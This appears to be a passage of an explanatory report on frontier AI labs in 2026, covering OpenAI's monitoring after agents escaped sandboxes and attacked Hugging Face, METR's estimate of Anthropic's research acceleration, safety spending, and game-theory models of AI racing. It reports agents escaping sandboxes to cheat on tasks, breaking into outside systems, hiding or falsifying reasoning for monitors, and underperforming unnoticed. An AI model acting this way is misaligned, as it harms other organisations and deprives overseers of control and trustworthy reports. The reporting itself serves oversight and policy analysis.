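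The Decoder reports that Anthropic has described incidents similar to OpenAI's, in which agents escaped sandboxes to cheat on tasks, and that METR has documented dozens more across all the major AI companies. METR wants companies to keep systematic records and let independent researchers investigate the most serious cases, or at least review the investigation. Without common records, nobody can compare how often these incidents happen at each company.

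### Protecting the company's own systems

After the attack, OpenAI tested how often a model tried to break into surrounding systems under different conditions. The rate could fall to less than a hundredth of that in the test setting when the model ran with the instructions and software that come with OpenAI's public products. In this respect, customers had a safer version of the model than OpenAI's own researchers.

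Testers need to remove the filter that blocks hacking requests, or a capable model would look harmless. But they can still restrict which computers the model can reach, watch what it does and stop it if it leaves the task. OpenAI relied too heavily on the sandbox.

Under new rules in OpenAI's technical report, high-risk work can no longer access the internet directly or through another service, though it may use stored copies of web pages where necessary. Other research can fetch live pages only with case-by-case approval. By November, OpenAI said it trained frontier models without any internet connection.

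OpenAI also extended its monitoring. Before July, it focused on employees' use of coding agents and on frontier training runs, which it considered the riskiest. It now also monitors all reinforcement learning and testing in which a model at least as capable as Sol uses tools. According to OpenAI, detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and send anything suspicious to slower automated systems that examine the whole sequence of actions.

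For the most serious alerts, staff have 30 minutes to rule out a real problem or pause the work. OpenAI is also clarifying who can stop a run and who must approve restarting it. That addresses the failure of 27 June more directly than a better detector would, because a detector worked that day and people decided to continue.

OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, because the agents often wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI improved the monitors using what it learned from the attack, so a new kind of misbehaviour could be harder to catch. The incident of 20 September is a better test. The monitors worked quickly that day, but the August controls did not keep the model offline or ensure a quick shutdown.

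OpenAI is also trying to change how its models respond to impossible tasks. It is expanding training that rewards a model for reporting a broken task or stopping safely, and it is teaching models to distrust instructions from agents with no authority over them. If this works, the monitors will have fewer escapes to catch.

### How models help to build their successors

A researcher can ask a model to write the code for an experiment, run it, find the errors and analyse the results. This gives the researcher time to try more ideas, and the best go into the next model, which may be a better research assistant. A flaw can also pass from one model to the next if staff miss it in the code or data the first model produced. All this happens inside the company, often before the public has seen either model.

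By mid-2026 Anthropic's developers were producing eight times as much code as they had before coding agents, according to The Decoder. Anthropic acknowledged that this almost certainly overstated the productivity gain. In a March survey of 130 employees, the median estimate was that Mythos Preview increased their output fourfold, though the company thought the true figure was somewhat lower. By October, staff using its strongest internal model put the increase at about twelvefold on average.

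Even honest estimates of this kind can be a poor guide to the pace of the whole company. Suppose programming takes up half the time on a project, and AI makes it 12 times as fast. The other half, perhaps spent waiting for experiments and deciding what to do next, takes as long as before. The project would then take about 54% of its original time, which is less than twice as fast. METR treated the October answers as very weak evidence, partly because employees gave them in informal polls and put little effort into them.

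METR studied Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. The baseline was the rate of progress between March 2024 and October 2025. The Infobae news report *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times that rate.

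METR relied largely on an index that combines results from many standard tests, or benchmarks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that progress on this index since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI but considered that share very uncertain.

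The index may exaggerate real progress because it covers tasks with answers that are easy to check. A model can improve a lot on these tasks without improving as much at choosing a research direction. METR also notes that progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period, which would make the recent pace look more impressive. But progress could accelerate further if AI takes over more of the research. METR saw no major obstacle to continued progress over the next 12 months, but it was not confident and had changed its mind several times.

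Readers cannot check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made the work harder to verify and said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. Speeding up other developers is a reasonable safety concern, but withholding the details also protects Anthropic's lead, and outsiders cannot tell how much each reason mattered.

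### Has AI doubled the pace of progress?

Anthropic's own estimates were lower. In September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of 1.5 times or more, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7 times. METR said its figure was higher than the Haiku estimate because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. Much of that gap therefore comes from different data, not necessarily from a disagreement about method.

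Progress could also have doubled without AI alone having doubled it. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7 (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). Anthropic could therefore be right to deny that AI had doubled its pace even if METR was right to report that the pace had roughly doubled. But at 2.8, the top of the confidence interval, the same calculation gives about 2.4 for AI alone, which would mean AI had more than doubled the pace.

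Anthropic's policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. METR's Ajeya Cotra said that, from her reading of the report and the policy, Anthropic had already crossed it. McCandlish promised a report on where the company stood. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covered an earlier Anthropic risk report, had warned that research could accelerate substantially before AI automated all of it. A company that waits for full automation before strengthening its safeguards could therefore act too late.

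The acceleration in AI development is clear only when internal models are included. Thezvi points out that someone looking only at released models could argue that progress had not sped up, apart from a jump with Mythos. A regulator that waits for each release would therefore be judging the pace of development from old data.

### A wait of 14 days

Anthropic plans to wait 14 days before using a new model for research on its successors, to try to interrupt this cycle. Staff could still use the model for safety work during the wait.

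The three recent internal models in METR's report finished training in July, August–September and September–October. If a new model arrives about every six weeks, Anthropic's capability researchers would spend a third of their time without the latest one. They would lose much less than a third of their progress, because they could keep using the previous model.

The exemption is sensible, since delaying safety research would defeat part of the purpose. But the same experiment can improve both safety and capability. Teaching a model to stop cheating on programming tasks makes it safer and also makes it a better programmer for the next research project. Anthropic would have to decide which experiments qualify, and its staff would have a reason to describe useful work as safety work.

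Outsiders could not normally tell whether the company had kept to the rule, because they don't see when training ends or what employees ask a model to do. The public knows roughly when those three models finished training only because METR had access, and METR referred to the models by codenames. The METR staff now working inside Anthropic might be able to compare the date training ended with records of the model's use. That comparison would show whether the company had kept to the rule only if the records gave the purpose of the work as well as the time.

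A wait after training would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face either. The agents first escaped during training, and the attack began in a hacking test, the kind of work a company might do during the 14 days. The wait gives testers time to find problems, but the company still has to test the model safely.

### Models that staff don't want to release

Some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubt that their companies' strongest models will ever be safe enough for the public. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) cites more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. They said the models had proved difficult or impossible to control in some internal tests, and the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for their monitors. Staff disagreed about whether to keep future frontier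 models for internal use only, and some questioned whether to train new ones at all.

The sources are anonymous, and worried employees are more likely to talk to a journalist, so the report cannot show how common these views are. Other evidence does support the concern about monitoring. OpenAI's own monitor usually failed to notice when Astra followed instructions to underperform. OpenAI told Mills that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down even if doing so harmed its own interests.

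Keeping a model internal prevents most misuse by outsiders. A criminal cannot ask it for help with a weapon or a cyberattack without stealing it or gaining access through an employee. If a model's main danger is what customers might do with it, using it only internally is safer than releasing it generally.

The comparison changes if the model itself may misbehave. Internal agents can have access to source code, research computers and the training of their successors, while a customer's agent normally works outside those systems. The July attack shows that internal models can also harm other companies, which suggests that a company should meet its release standards for alignment and monitoring before its own staff start using a model. The attack is not an argument for release, because releasing such a model would create many more opportunities for harm.

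An internal-only policy would also reduce what the public learns, because there might be no system card and no customers to discover problems that tests missed. A few companies could keep using the best models to accelerate research while everyone else judged the technology by weaker products. Some of Mills' sources see a compromise in offering the results through narrower products for fields such as science and mathematics. This would limit what customers could do but leave the risks from internal use in place.

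A company can also keep a model and stop using it. On 25 July OpenAI ended all training and use of the prototype behind the Hugging Face attack and moved the weights to restricted storage. Someone could still steal the weights, but the model could no longer break into anything or help to build a successor. The company also gave up whatever the model might have contributed to its research.

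## How do developers divide money, computing power and staff between capability and safety?

A frontier developer books chips and data centres years before it knows what the models trained on them will be able to do. Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company must publish before selling shares to the public, describes these commitments in unusual detail. The company filed it on 26 October 2026 and listed on the Nasdaq stock exchange on 19 November. OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures for safety work are much harder to interpret.

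### Chips booked until 2036

Anthropic must pay at least $114.5 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, largely regardless of how much capacity it uses, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). The Google deal runs through 2033 and the Amazon deal through 2036. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reports that Anthropic also expects to pay $125 billion to $150 billion for further computing capacity on Google-designed chips, which suppliers will deliver between 2028 and 2031. Chips delivered in 2030 will probably run models that nobody has designed yet.

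*Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) counts contracts in Anthropic's prospectus that could add up to $807 billion. That total includes deals Anthropic can cancel. The company has committed to at least $417 billion since late 2025, which Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* equates to nearly 13 years of revenue at the pace of early 2026. But revenue reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter, and at that pace the commitments equal about six years of revenue. Whether Anthropic can afford them therefore depends heavily on growth. Early in 2026, Amodei said in a podcast that a company would go bankrupt if it bought capacity for tenfold annual growth and got fivefold growth.

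Around 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year came from customers who pay for its Claude models by usage. These customers can cut their spending quickly, while Anthropic's bills stay the same. Anthropic warned investors that slower growth could leave it short of cash and make it more likely to default on its financing agreements, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

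Anthropic expected to pay SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month once all the promised computing capacity arrived, probably in December 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). At that rate, it would pay about $4.3 billion over six weeks, the length of the delay to its next pretraining run. Anthropic can still use the chips during the delay to serve customers, run smaller experiments or test safeguards. The cost of the delay is therefore what the new model would have earned minus what the company gains from those other uses, not the $4.3 billion. Nobody outside Anthropic can calculate either amount.

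Anthropic can survive a delay of a few weeks. It held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June and made its first operating profit, of almost $1 billion, in the second quarter. A pause of a year or more would be much harder. Between December and June, Anthropic's signed leases that had not yet begun rose from about $50 billion to $321 billion. As those leases start, it will have to pay more each month whether or not it has a new model to sell.

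Anthropic's corporate structure gives it some protection from investors who would prefer a faster schedule. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company has a legal duty to balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated public benefit and the interests of people its conduct affects. Its seven co-founders also control 50.1% of the votes on most matters. They can accept lower profits for the sake of safety, but the company still has to pay Google and Amazon.

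### How much revenue depends on new models?

More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter came from models less than six months old, Yeni Şafak reports. This figure probably overstates the cost of delaying a release, because customers tend to move to the newest model when it appears, and many would have kept paying for the old one if Anthropic had released nothing. If Anthropic delayed every model by six weeks, each could still have six months as the company's newest product. The company would lose the most if customers left for a rival's better model during a delay.

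Business customers can easily switch to another developer's model. In the first half of 2026, 48% of Anthropic's revenue came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which also offer competing models, so these customers can switch without finding a new supplier. Prices are also falling. OpenAI made a fivefold cut in July, and Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models by 20% in September. An ageing model therefore soon has to compete with cheaper ones.

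Anthropic's quarterly growth slowed from about 140% to 45% in the third quarter, though revenue still rose by about $5 billion from the previous quarter. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi attributes the slowdown partly to a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with rivals', but also mentions claims that customers use less AI in the summer. A few months of weaker models seem to have slowed Anthropic's growth without reducing its sales. However, demand for AI was rising quickly at the time, and a similar period could do more damage in a slower market.

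### What internal use is worth

Delaying a model's internal use also has a price. In April 2026, Anthropic's own use of Claude, valued at customer prices, exceeded its monthly spending on staff for the first time, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* (2026). The comparison comes from an amended version of the prospectus and excludes share-based pay. The value of internal use grew more than 250-fold between January and September, when Claude was writing over 90% of the company's code contributions.

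Customer prices are a poor guide to the benefit of internal use, because if an engineer has ten agents attempt the same task and discards nine of the results, the calculation counts all ten. METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled also suggests that the benefits grew far more slowly than the use. Still, Anthropic told investors that computing power for internal use continuously accelerates its development and strengthens its lead. A company that believes this has a strong reason to give staff each new model as soon as it can. Even so, Johnson quotes Amodei saying that Anthropic recently delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its controls.

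Training, customers, internal research and safety tests all compete for the same chips. When capacity is short, an hour of testing takes chips from work that could earn money or improve the next model. When a training run is briefly on hold, the same test may cost very little, because the company has already committed to paying for the chips. That fixed commitment also makes a long pause expensive.

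### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic said in the prospectus that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" that don't adopt similar constraints. It also acknowledged that using AI to speed up research may advance its models' abilities faster than it can develop safeguards, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026). CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company also admitted new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate them properly.

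Companies list many risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so a warning that something could happen is weak evidence of how likely it is. But false statements in a prospectus can bring legal penalties, so it is more reliable than a blog post on matters of fact. Thezvi thinks Anthropic played down both the dangers of AI and its own willingness to pay for safety in order to sound like a normal company. This is plausible because the prospectus was written for investors. If so, the prospectus is better evidence of what delay costs Anthropic than of how much delay it would accept.

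### Five figures for safety work

OpenAI and Anthropic have each disclosed some numbers about the resources they give to safety.

| Company and date | Figure | What it is a share of | What it describes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, July 2023 | 20% of computing power | Capacity OpenAI had secured by that date | A promise to one team over four years |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | About 20% for monitoring | Computing power used to run the models being monitored | An extra running cost |
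| OpenAI, September 2026 | 5% to 10% of computing power | OpenAI's computing power | A shift towards safety work |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | About 150 product engineers | About 3% of some 5,300 employees | A transfer of staff |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | More than 100 technical staff | About 2% of some 5,300 employees | A transfer of staff |

OpenAI made the 2023 promise to its Superalignment team, which was looking for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. Both of the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year after announcing it. Leike said the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received the promised 20%.

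Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the team's share of the company's computing power would have shrunk. The promise covered 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If total capacity then grew tenfold, that amount would be only 2% of the total.

The monitoring figure is a percentage of a much smaller part of a company's computing power. Suppose a company has 100 units and uses 40 for pretraining, 40 for customers and 20 to run agents in research and tests. If it monitors only those agents, and monitoring adds 20% to their computing use, it needs four more units, or 4% of its original capacity. OpenAI's 20% estimate is an average, and the amount varies between types of work. It excludes the work of the engineers who rebuilt the company's research systems after the Hugging Face attack, which caused significant costs and delays, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts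 major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

In September 2026 Mark Chen, a senior research executive at OpenAI, said that 5% to 10% of computing power had moved to safety work. This is an increase, so safety work's total share depends on what it had before. If it had 2%, it would now have 7% to 12%, and if it had 10%, 15% to 20%. Some of the computing power that moved may be used for monitoring, so adding Chen's figure to the computing power used for monitoring could count some of it twice.

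### Moving people

Anthropic's transfers took staff from different parts of the company. In August it moved product engineers, which mainly slows product development. The November transfers affect capability research more directly. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that those staff came from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running trained models). They joined projects on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Anthropic had already moved dozens of people from the same three teams indefinitely.

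The percentages in the table are shares of Anthropic's whole workforce, including sales and administration, because only the total headcount is available. They therefore understate the effect on the three teams that lost staff. If those teams had 1,000 members between them, for instance, losing 100 would shrink them by 10%.

But a fast-growing company can also replace people quickly. Anthropic's workforce grew more than fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026, an average of about 200 people a month, or 100 about every two weeks. If most new recruits joined the capability teams, those teams could soon be larger than before. Replacing experienced people takes longer, and Mathur writes in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the November group included some senior technical leaders.

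Staff numbers are also becoming a less useful measure as Claude does more of the work. Ten safety researchers with plenty of computing power may achieve more than 50 with very little. An outsider judging Anthropic's priorities would need to know how the company divides both its employees and its AI agents between safety and capability.

### What counts as safety spending?

Much of the work that makes a model safer also makes it easier to sell. OpenAI is training its models to be more honest about what they have done and what they cannot do, which helps staff oversee them and helps customers who need to know whether an agent finished a task. Anthropic has built highly restricted computing clusters to protect its most sensitive models from theft, both by criminals who could misuse dangerous weights and by competitors seeking trade secrets. Anthropic has also fixed more than 18,000 security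 issues in its internal systems, which any large software company would want to do.

Spending on misuse classifiers is particularly hard to categorize. The classifiers prevent harm, but they also let a developer sell the public a model it would otherwise have to restrict, so an accountant could reasonably count them under either safety or product development.

A strict definition would count as safety only what a company would not have done for profit alone. This would include a test that delays a profitable launch but might exclude most security work, even though the theft of model weights could be catastrophic. The definition is also hard to apply, because nobody can observe what the company would have done if it cared only about profit. Amodei says many people have joined Anthropic because of its responsible practices, so a practice that seems to bring in no money may recover some of its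 cost by attracting staff.

A broad definition of safety spending would count all work that reduces risk, whatever the motive. That suits someone who cares about results, but it would let a company raise its reported safety spending by relabelling projects. Tech Trenches criticises the safety exemption in Anthropic's 14-day wait for the same reason. Independent auditors could reduce this problem by applying the same definition to every company every year, though they would still have to make many debatable decisions about individual projects.

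Some of the largest costs of safety are lost revenue, which would not appear in a safety budget. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies or commercial terms. Catching these customers sooner would have cost Anthropic some of that revenue. Some of them had broken only commercial terms, which may have nothing to do with dangerous use. A safety budget would also leave out sales lost while a developer holds back a model.

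Higher safety spending doesn't necessarily slow progress. In its amended prospectus, Anthropic said it believed its investments in safety techniques would let it get "substantially more leverage from Claude" in developing AI models. If so, safety spending today could help the company build more capable models sooner.

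## What do models of competition predict about safety and speed?

A developer with chips booked until 2036 loses money when it slows down, and it may lose its place in the industry if its rivals don't slow down too. Economists study this problem with games in which a few imaginary firms choose how fast to develop AI, and each firm's best choice depends on what the others do. They look for an equilibrium, a set of choices where no firm could do better by changing only its own. Unlike the game about early access for defenders, which had only one developer, the games below have at least two, and in most of them a disaster at one firm also ruins the others.

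### A race with one winner

Much of the later work starts from *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) restates the 2016 paper's game with formulas. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is also the chance of avoiding disaster if that team wins. Safety work slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. A team's "enmity" measures how bad it considers a rival's victory compared with a disaster. At an enmity of 0.5, it considers a rival's victory half as bad as a disaster.

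Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is 0.2 ahead of the runner-up, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can win only by choosing less than s − 0.2. With a prize of 1, winning is worth just under s − 0.2 to the runner-up, and losing is worth 0.5 × s. The two are equal when s is 0.4. If the leader chose a higher s, the runner-up would gain by cutting its own safety and overtaking. The leader therefore chooses 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster.

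In this model, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With enmity at 0.5, halving the lead from 0.2 to 0.1 raises the chance of disaster from 60% to 80%. Adding teams also tends to raise the risk, because it tends to narrow the gap between the best two. If capabilities fall at random between 0 and 0.5, that gap averages 0.5 ÷ (n + 1), where n is the number of teams. At the same level of enmity, the average chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five.

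Bova and colleagues use the game to study a windfall clause, a promise by every firm to donate part of any enormous profits from AI. The clause makes losing less bad for a firm because the winner keeps less. The leader in the example would raise its safety from 0.4 to 0.72 if the winner had to give half its prize to causes that the firms disliked only a fifth as much as a disaster. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that the firms would have to trust an immensely powerful winner to keep its promise.

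Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn reach a related result in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026). According to Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), they find that fragmentation shifts a fixed pool of industry resources towards speed. If so, splitting one developer into two could make the industry less safe even if its total resources stayed the same. But in both of these games each firm makes one choice and can't revise it, whereas a real developer can see what a rival does and change course.

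### A safety threshold that rises

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, let two firms watch each other and change speed at any time. They ask when firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government making them. The game has these rules:

- Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing), and its capability is the sum of its past progress.
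- A safety threshold, which stands for the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a constant speed g, somewhere between 0 and 1.
- There is no danger while both firms are at or below the threshold. Once either is above it, a disaster can happen at any moment, at a rate called the hazard, and would permanently end both firms' profits.
- A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at rate β as its rival's does. Because α is larger than β, both earn more when they advance together.
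- Firms discount future profits at rate r.

Two firms that start at the threshold can race, which takes them above it at once, or pace, which means moving at speed g to stay exactly on it. This example assumes α = 0.5, β = 0.2, g = 0.5 and r = 0.4 per period, where a period can be any length of time. It also assumes that each firm's profit starts at 1 and that the hazard is flat, meaning it is the same however far above the threshold the firms are.

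If both firms pace, profits grow at 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 0.15 per period. With a discount rate of 0.4, the present value of later profits shrinks at 0.4 − 0.15 = 0.25 per period, so the whole stream is worth 1 ÷ 0.25 = 4. If both race, profits grow at 0.3, and the present value shrinks at 0.1 plus the hazard.

| Hazard per period | Value if both pace | Value if both race | Possible equilibrium |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
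| 0.1 | 4 | 5 | Racing only |
| 0.15 | 4 | 4 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.2 | 4 | 3.33 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.3 | 4 | 2.5 | Pacing only |

Racing and pacing have equal value at a hazard of (1 − g)(α − β) = 0.15. Below that, a promise to pace forever cannot hold, because either firm can guarantee itself at least the racing value by racing, whatever its rival does. At a hazard of 0.1, the racing value is 5 and the pacing value is 4.

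The firms treat a hazard of 0.1 as low, although it implies a 63% chance of disaster within ten periods of racing. They accept this risk because they discount the future heavily and count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about the damage to everyone else.

### Why both firms may race when both would rather pace

At a hazard of 0.2, each firm would be better off if both paced, but they may still race because neither can make the other pace. Suppose one firm slows to the threshold's speed while its rival races. The slower firm faces the same hazard from its rival's AI, and its profit grows at only 0.05 per period. Its profit stream is worth 1 ÷ (0.4 − 0.05 + 0.2) = 1.82, compared with 3.33 if it also races, so a firm does better to race when its rival is racing.

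Racing from every position can no longer be an equilibrium once the hazard exceeds a second cutoff, (1 − g)α, which is 0.25 in the example. If a firm on the threshold has a small lead over a rival that will never slow down, the leader alone determines the danger until the rival catches up. By pacing for a while, the leader avoids the hazard but gives up 1 − g of progress per period, and each unit of progress adds α to its profit growth. Above the cutoff, the safe interval is worth more than the lost progress, even though the rival uses it to catch up.

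Between 0.15 and 0.25, the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. Both firms can keep pacing if each expects its rival to pace until either firm races, and to race forever after that. A firm that started racing would get a value of 3.33 instead of 4. The threat is credible because, in this range, racing is the best reply to a rival that races. A public commitment might therefore matter here even without a fine for breaking it, if it changed what competitors expected.

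Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs because pacing then sacrifices less growth. If g rose to 0.8, the cutoffs would fall to 0.06 and 0.1, and pacing would be the only equilibrium at a hazard of 0.2. This is a strong argument for funding safety research, but it is strongest when the hazard is flat. Fudenberg and Koh find that when the hazard rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium however close the speed of safety progress gets to the firms' top speed.

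The outcome also depends on where firms start. If capabilities are already far above the threshold, the leader keeps racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean giving up too much growth and leaving the firms exposed for too long. Firms that would have paced if they had started at the threshold may be unable to return to it.

### Capabilities that rivals cannot see

The analysis so far assumes that each firm sees its rival's progress immediately. Fudenberg and Koh also study a version in which a firm deploys each AI model a fixed time after developing it, and the rival learns about the model only when it is deployed. A firm that breaks an understanding to pace development can then build a lead before its rival responds, and it keeps that lead afterwards.

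With a hazard of 0.2 and the other numbers unchanged, a secret race is worth 5 − 1.67 × e^(−0.2L), where L is the lag in periods. Its value is 3.33 with no lag, 3.64 with a lag of one period and 4.09 with a lag of three. Pacing is worth 4, so cheating becomes the better choice at a lag of about 2.6 periods. Pacing fails at any lag if the hazard is below 0.15, and can hold at any lag if the hazard is 0.25 or higher. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance through an embedded evaluator such as METR.

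This suggests that longer testing before release may weaken mutual restraint, although Fudenberg and Koh don't discuss it. A company that tests a finished model for 20 working days instead of three keeps it out of rivals' sight for longer. If developers learn about each other only from releases, each gets more time to pull ahead unnoticed. Disclosing a model's capabilities when training ends would avoid this without shortening the tests. An embedded evaluator helps only if rivals hear what it finds, and Anthropic removed much of the most useful evidence from METR's report on its pace.

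The inference has limits. A few extra weeks may be too short to change anyone's decision, and testing might speed up safety progress, which the game treats as fixed. The game also assumes that a model creates no danger until its developer deploys it, an assumption OpenAI's agents disproved in July. If internal models are dangerous, a secret race is riskier for the firm that starts it, so cheating should be less attractive.

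Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman reached almost the opposite conclusion, that telling teams more about their positions in the race can increase the risk of disaster. This is probably because teams in their model choose only once. A team that learns a rival is close behind can respond only by cutting its own safety, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can punish a breach, so being watched deters them. Disclosure therefore looks more useful when companies expect to keep competing for years than when one decision could settle the race.

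### Choosing when to release

In Qi's *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (2026), a preprint labelled "preliminary and incomplete", two firms choose only when to release their AI models, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms choose how fast to develop. Each firm's model improves over time, quickly at first and then more slowly. In the worked example, the first to release takes 70% of the market.

A firm with no competitor would release at time 2.40, when further improvement no longer justifies the wait. With a competitor, each firm wants to release just before the other, which brings release forward from 2.40 to 0.38. The best release time for society, counting the harm that a poor model does to the public, is 2.64. By Qi's formula for quality, the model has reached 32% of its potential at 0.38, 91% at 2.40 and 93% at 2.64. Nearly all of the rush in this example comes from the fear of losing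 the market rather than from ignoring public harm, though the split depends on how much harm Qi assumes.

A tax equal to the harm delays release only to 0.78, because the first firm to release still takes most of the market. A minimum standard that a model must meet before release can delay it to 2.64. Adding firms makes the rush worse, and by Qi's formula a third firm would bring the first release forward to about 0.17. According to a sketched proof, competition also shortens staged releases, because a firm that starts with a few users gives up part of its first-mover advantage.

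Two of Qi's conclusions do not follow from the model. Qi has both firms releasing at time 0.38, but under the game's payoffs, a firm whose rival released then would earn more by waiting until 2.40, so 0.38 makes more sense as the date of the first release. Qi also claims that a compulsory wait between announcing a finished model and releasing it would lower quality, because firms would stop improving their models sooner in order to announce earlier. But the wait reduces the value of leading and of following in the same proportion, so it cancels out of the appendix's equation and leaves the announcement date unchanged. The public would get the same model later. The preprint is therefore not good evidence against waiting periods.

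A larger problem is that, in this game, more development always makes a model safer. That may be true of a chatbot with bugs or weak filters, but not of Astra, which was a better model than Sol and had far more dangerous hacking abilities.

### How much of the speed comes from competition?

Gan tries to quantify the effect of competition. In the model, three developers go through a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its computing power to use for capability research. A catastrophe at one ruins all three, and a developer that reaches the end of the period earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize.

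| Situation | Share spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They choose separately, but speed does not affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule binds all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| One rule binds all three, with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Racing developers move faster than they would under a common rule because they are competing for the prize, and because each weighs the danger to its own future profits but ignores the danger to its rivals'. Gan measures both effects by the smallest reduction in total hazard that would make a developer accept an extra month of delay. Under a common rule, that reduction is 0.25%, just enough to compensate for the wait. For a racing developer it is 8.3%, made up of the same 0.25%, another 0.5% from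 ignoring rivals' losses and 7.5% from the contest.

In Gan's model, racing carries a 75% risk of catastrophe, and moving to a common rule cuts that risk by 69 percentage points. Both the contest and developers' disregard for their rivals' losses contribute to this gap, and the contest's share depends on which is removed first. Removing the contest first cuts the risk by 63 points, or 91% of the gap. If developers first count their rivals' losses, the risk drops to 33%, and the contest accounts for only 39% of the gap. The average of the two shares is 65%. There is no single correct division because the two forces multiply each other. If racing carries a 25% risk instead, the contest's share is 69% when it is removed first, 20% when it is removed second, and 44% on average.

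Gan's figures suggest that one developer slowing down alone would reduce the risk substantially, but by much less than a common rule would. If one developer cut its research to 0.06%, its rivals would slow from 50% to 35%, and the risk would fall from 75% to 57%. That drop of 18 percentage points is about a quarter of what a common rule would achieve.

Safety work also reduces risk less when there is no speed limit. If all three developers raised the share of computing power they devote to safety from 5% to 25%, they would respond to the lower danger by racing harder, and the risk would be 54%. With the same share devoted to safety and a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4%. Gan therefore argues that the White House Accord will not slow the race, because it requires audits but lets each company set its own speed.

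Risk also rises with the number of competitors in this model, from 53% with two developers to 75% with three and 81% with four. These figures assume that adding developers doesn't change the industry's total danger at any given research share. If each newcomer instead adds its own fixed amount of danger, individual developers may slow down as others join, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

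An unexpected result is that complete openness would work as well as a common rule. If every developer published its capability findings immediately, nobody could get ahead, and each would face the full danger of its own research. Gan acknowledges that real publication is late and incomplete, and that it also reaches foreign competitors. The calculation doesn't cover criminals who use what developers publish.

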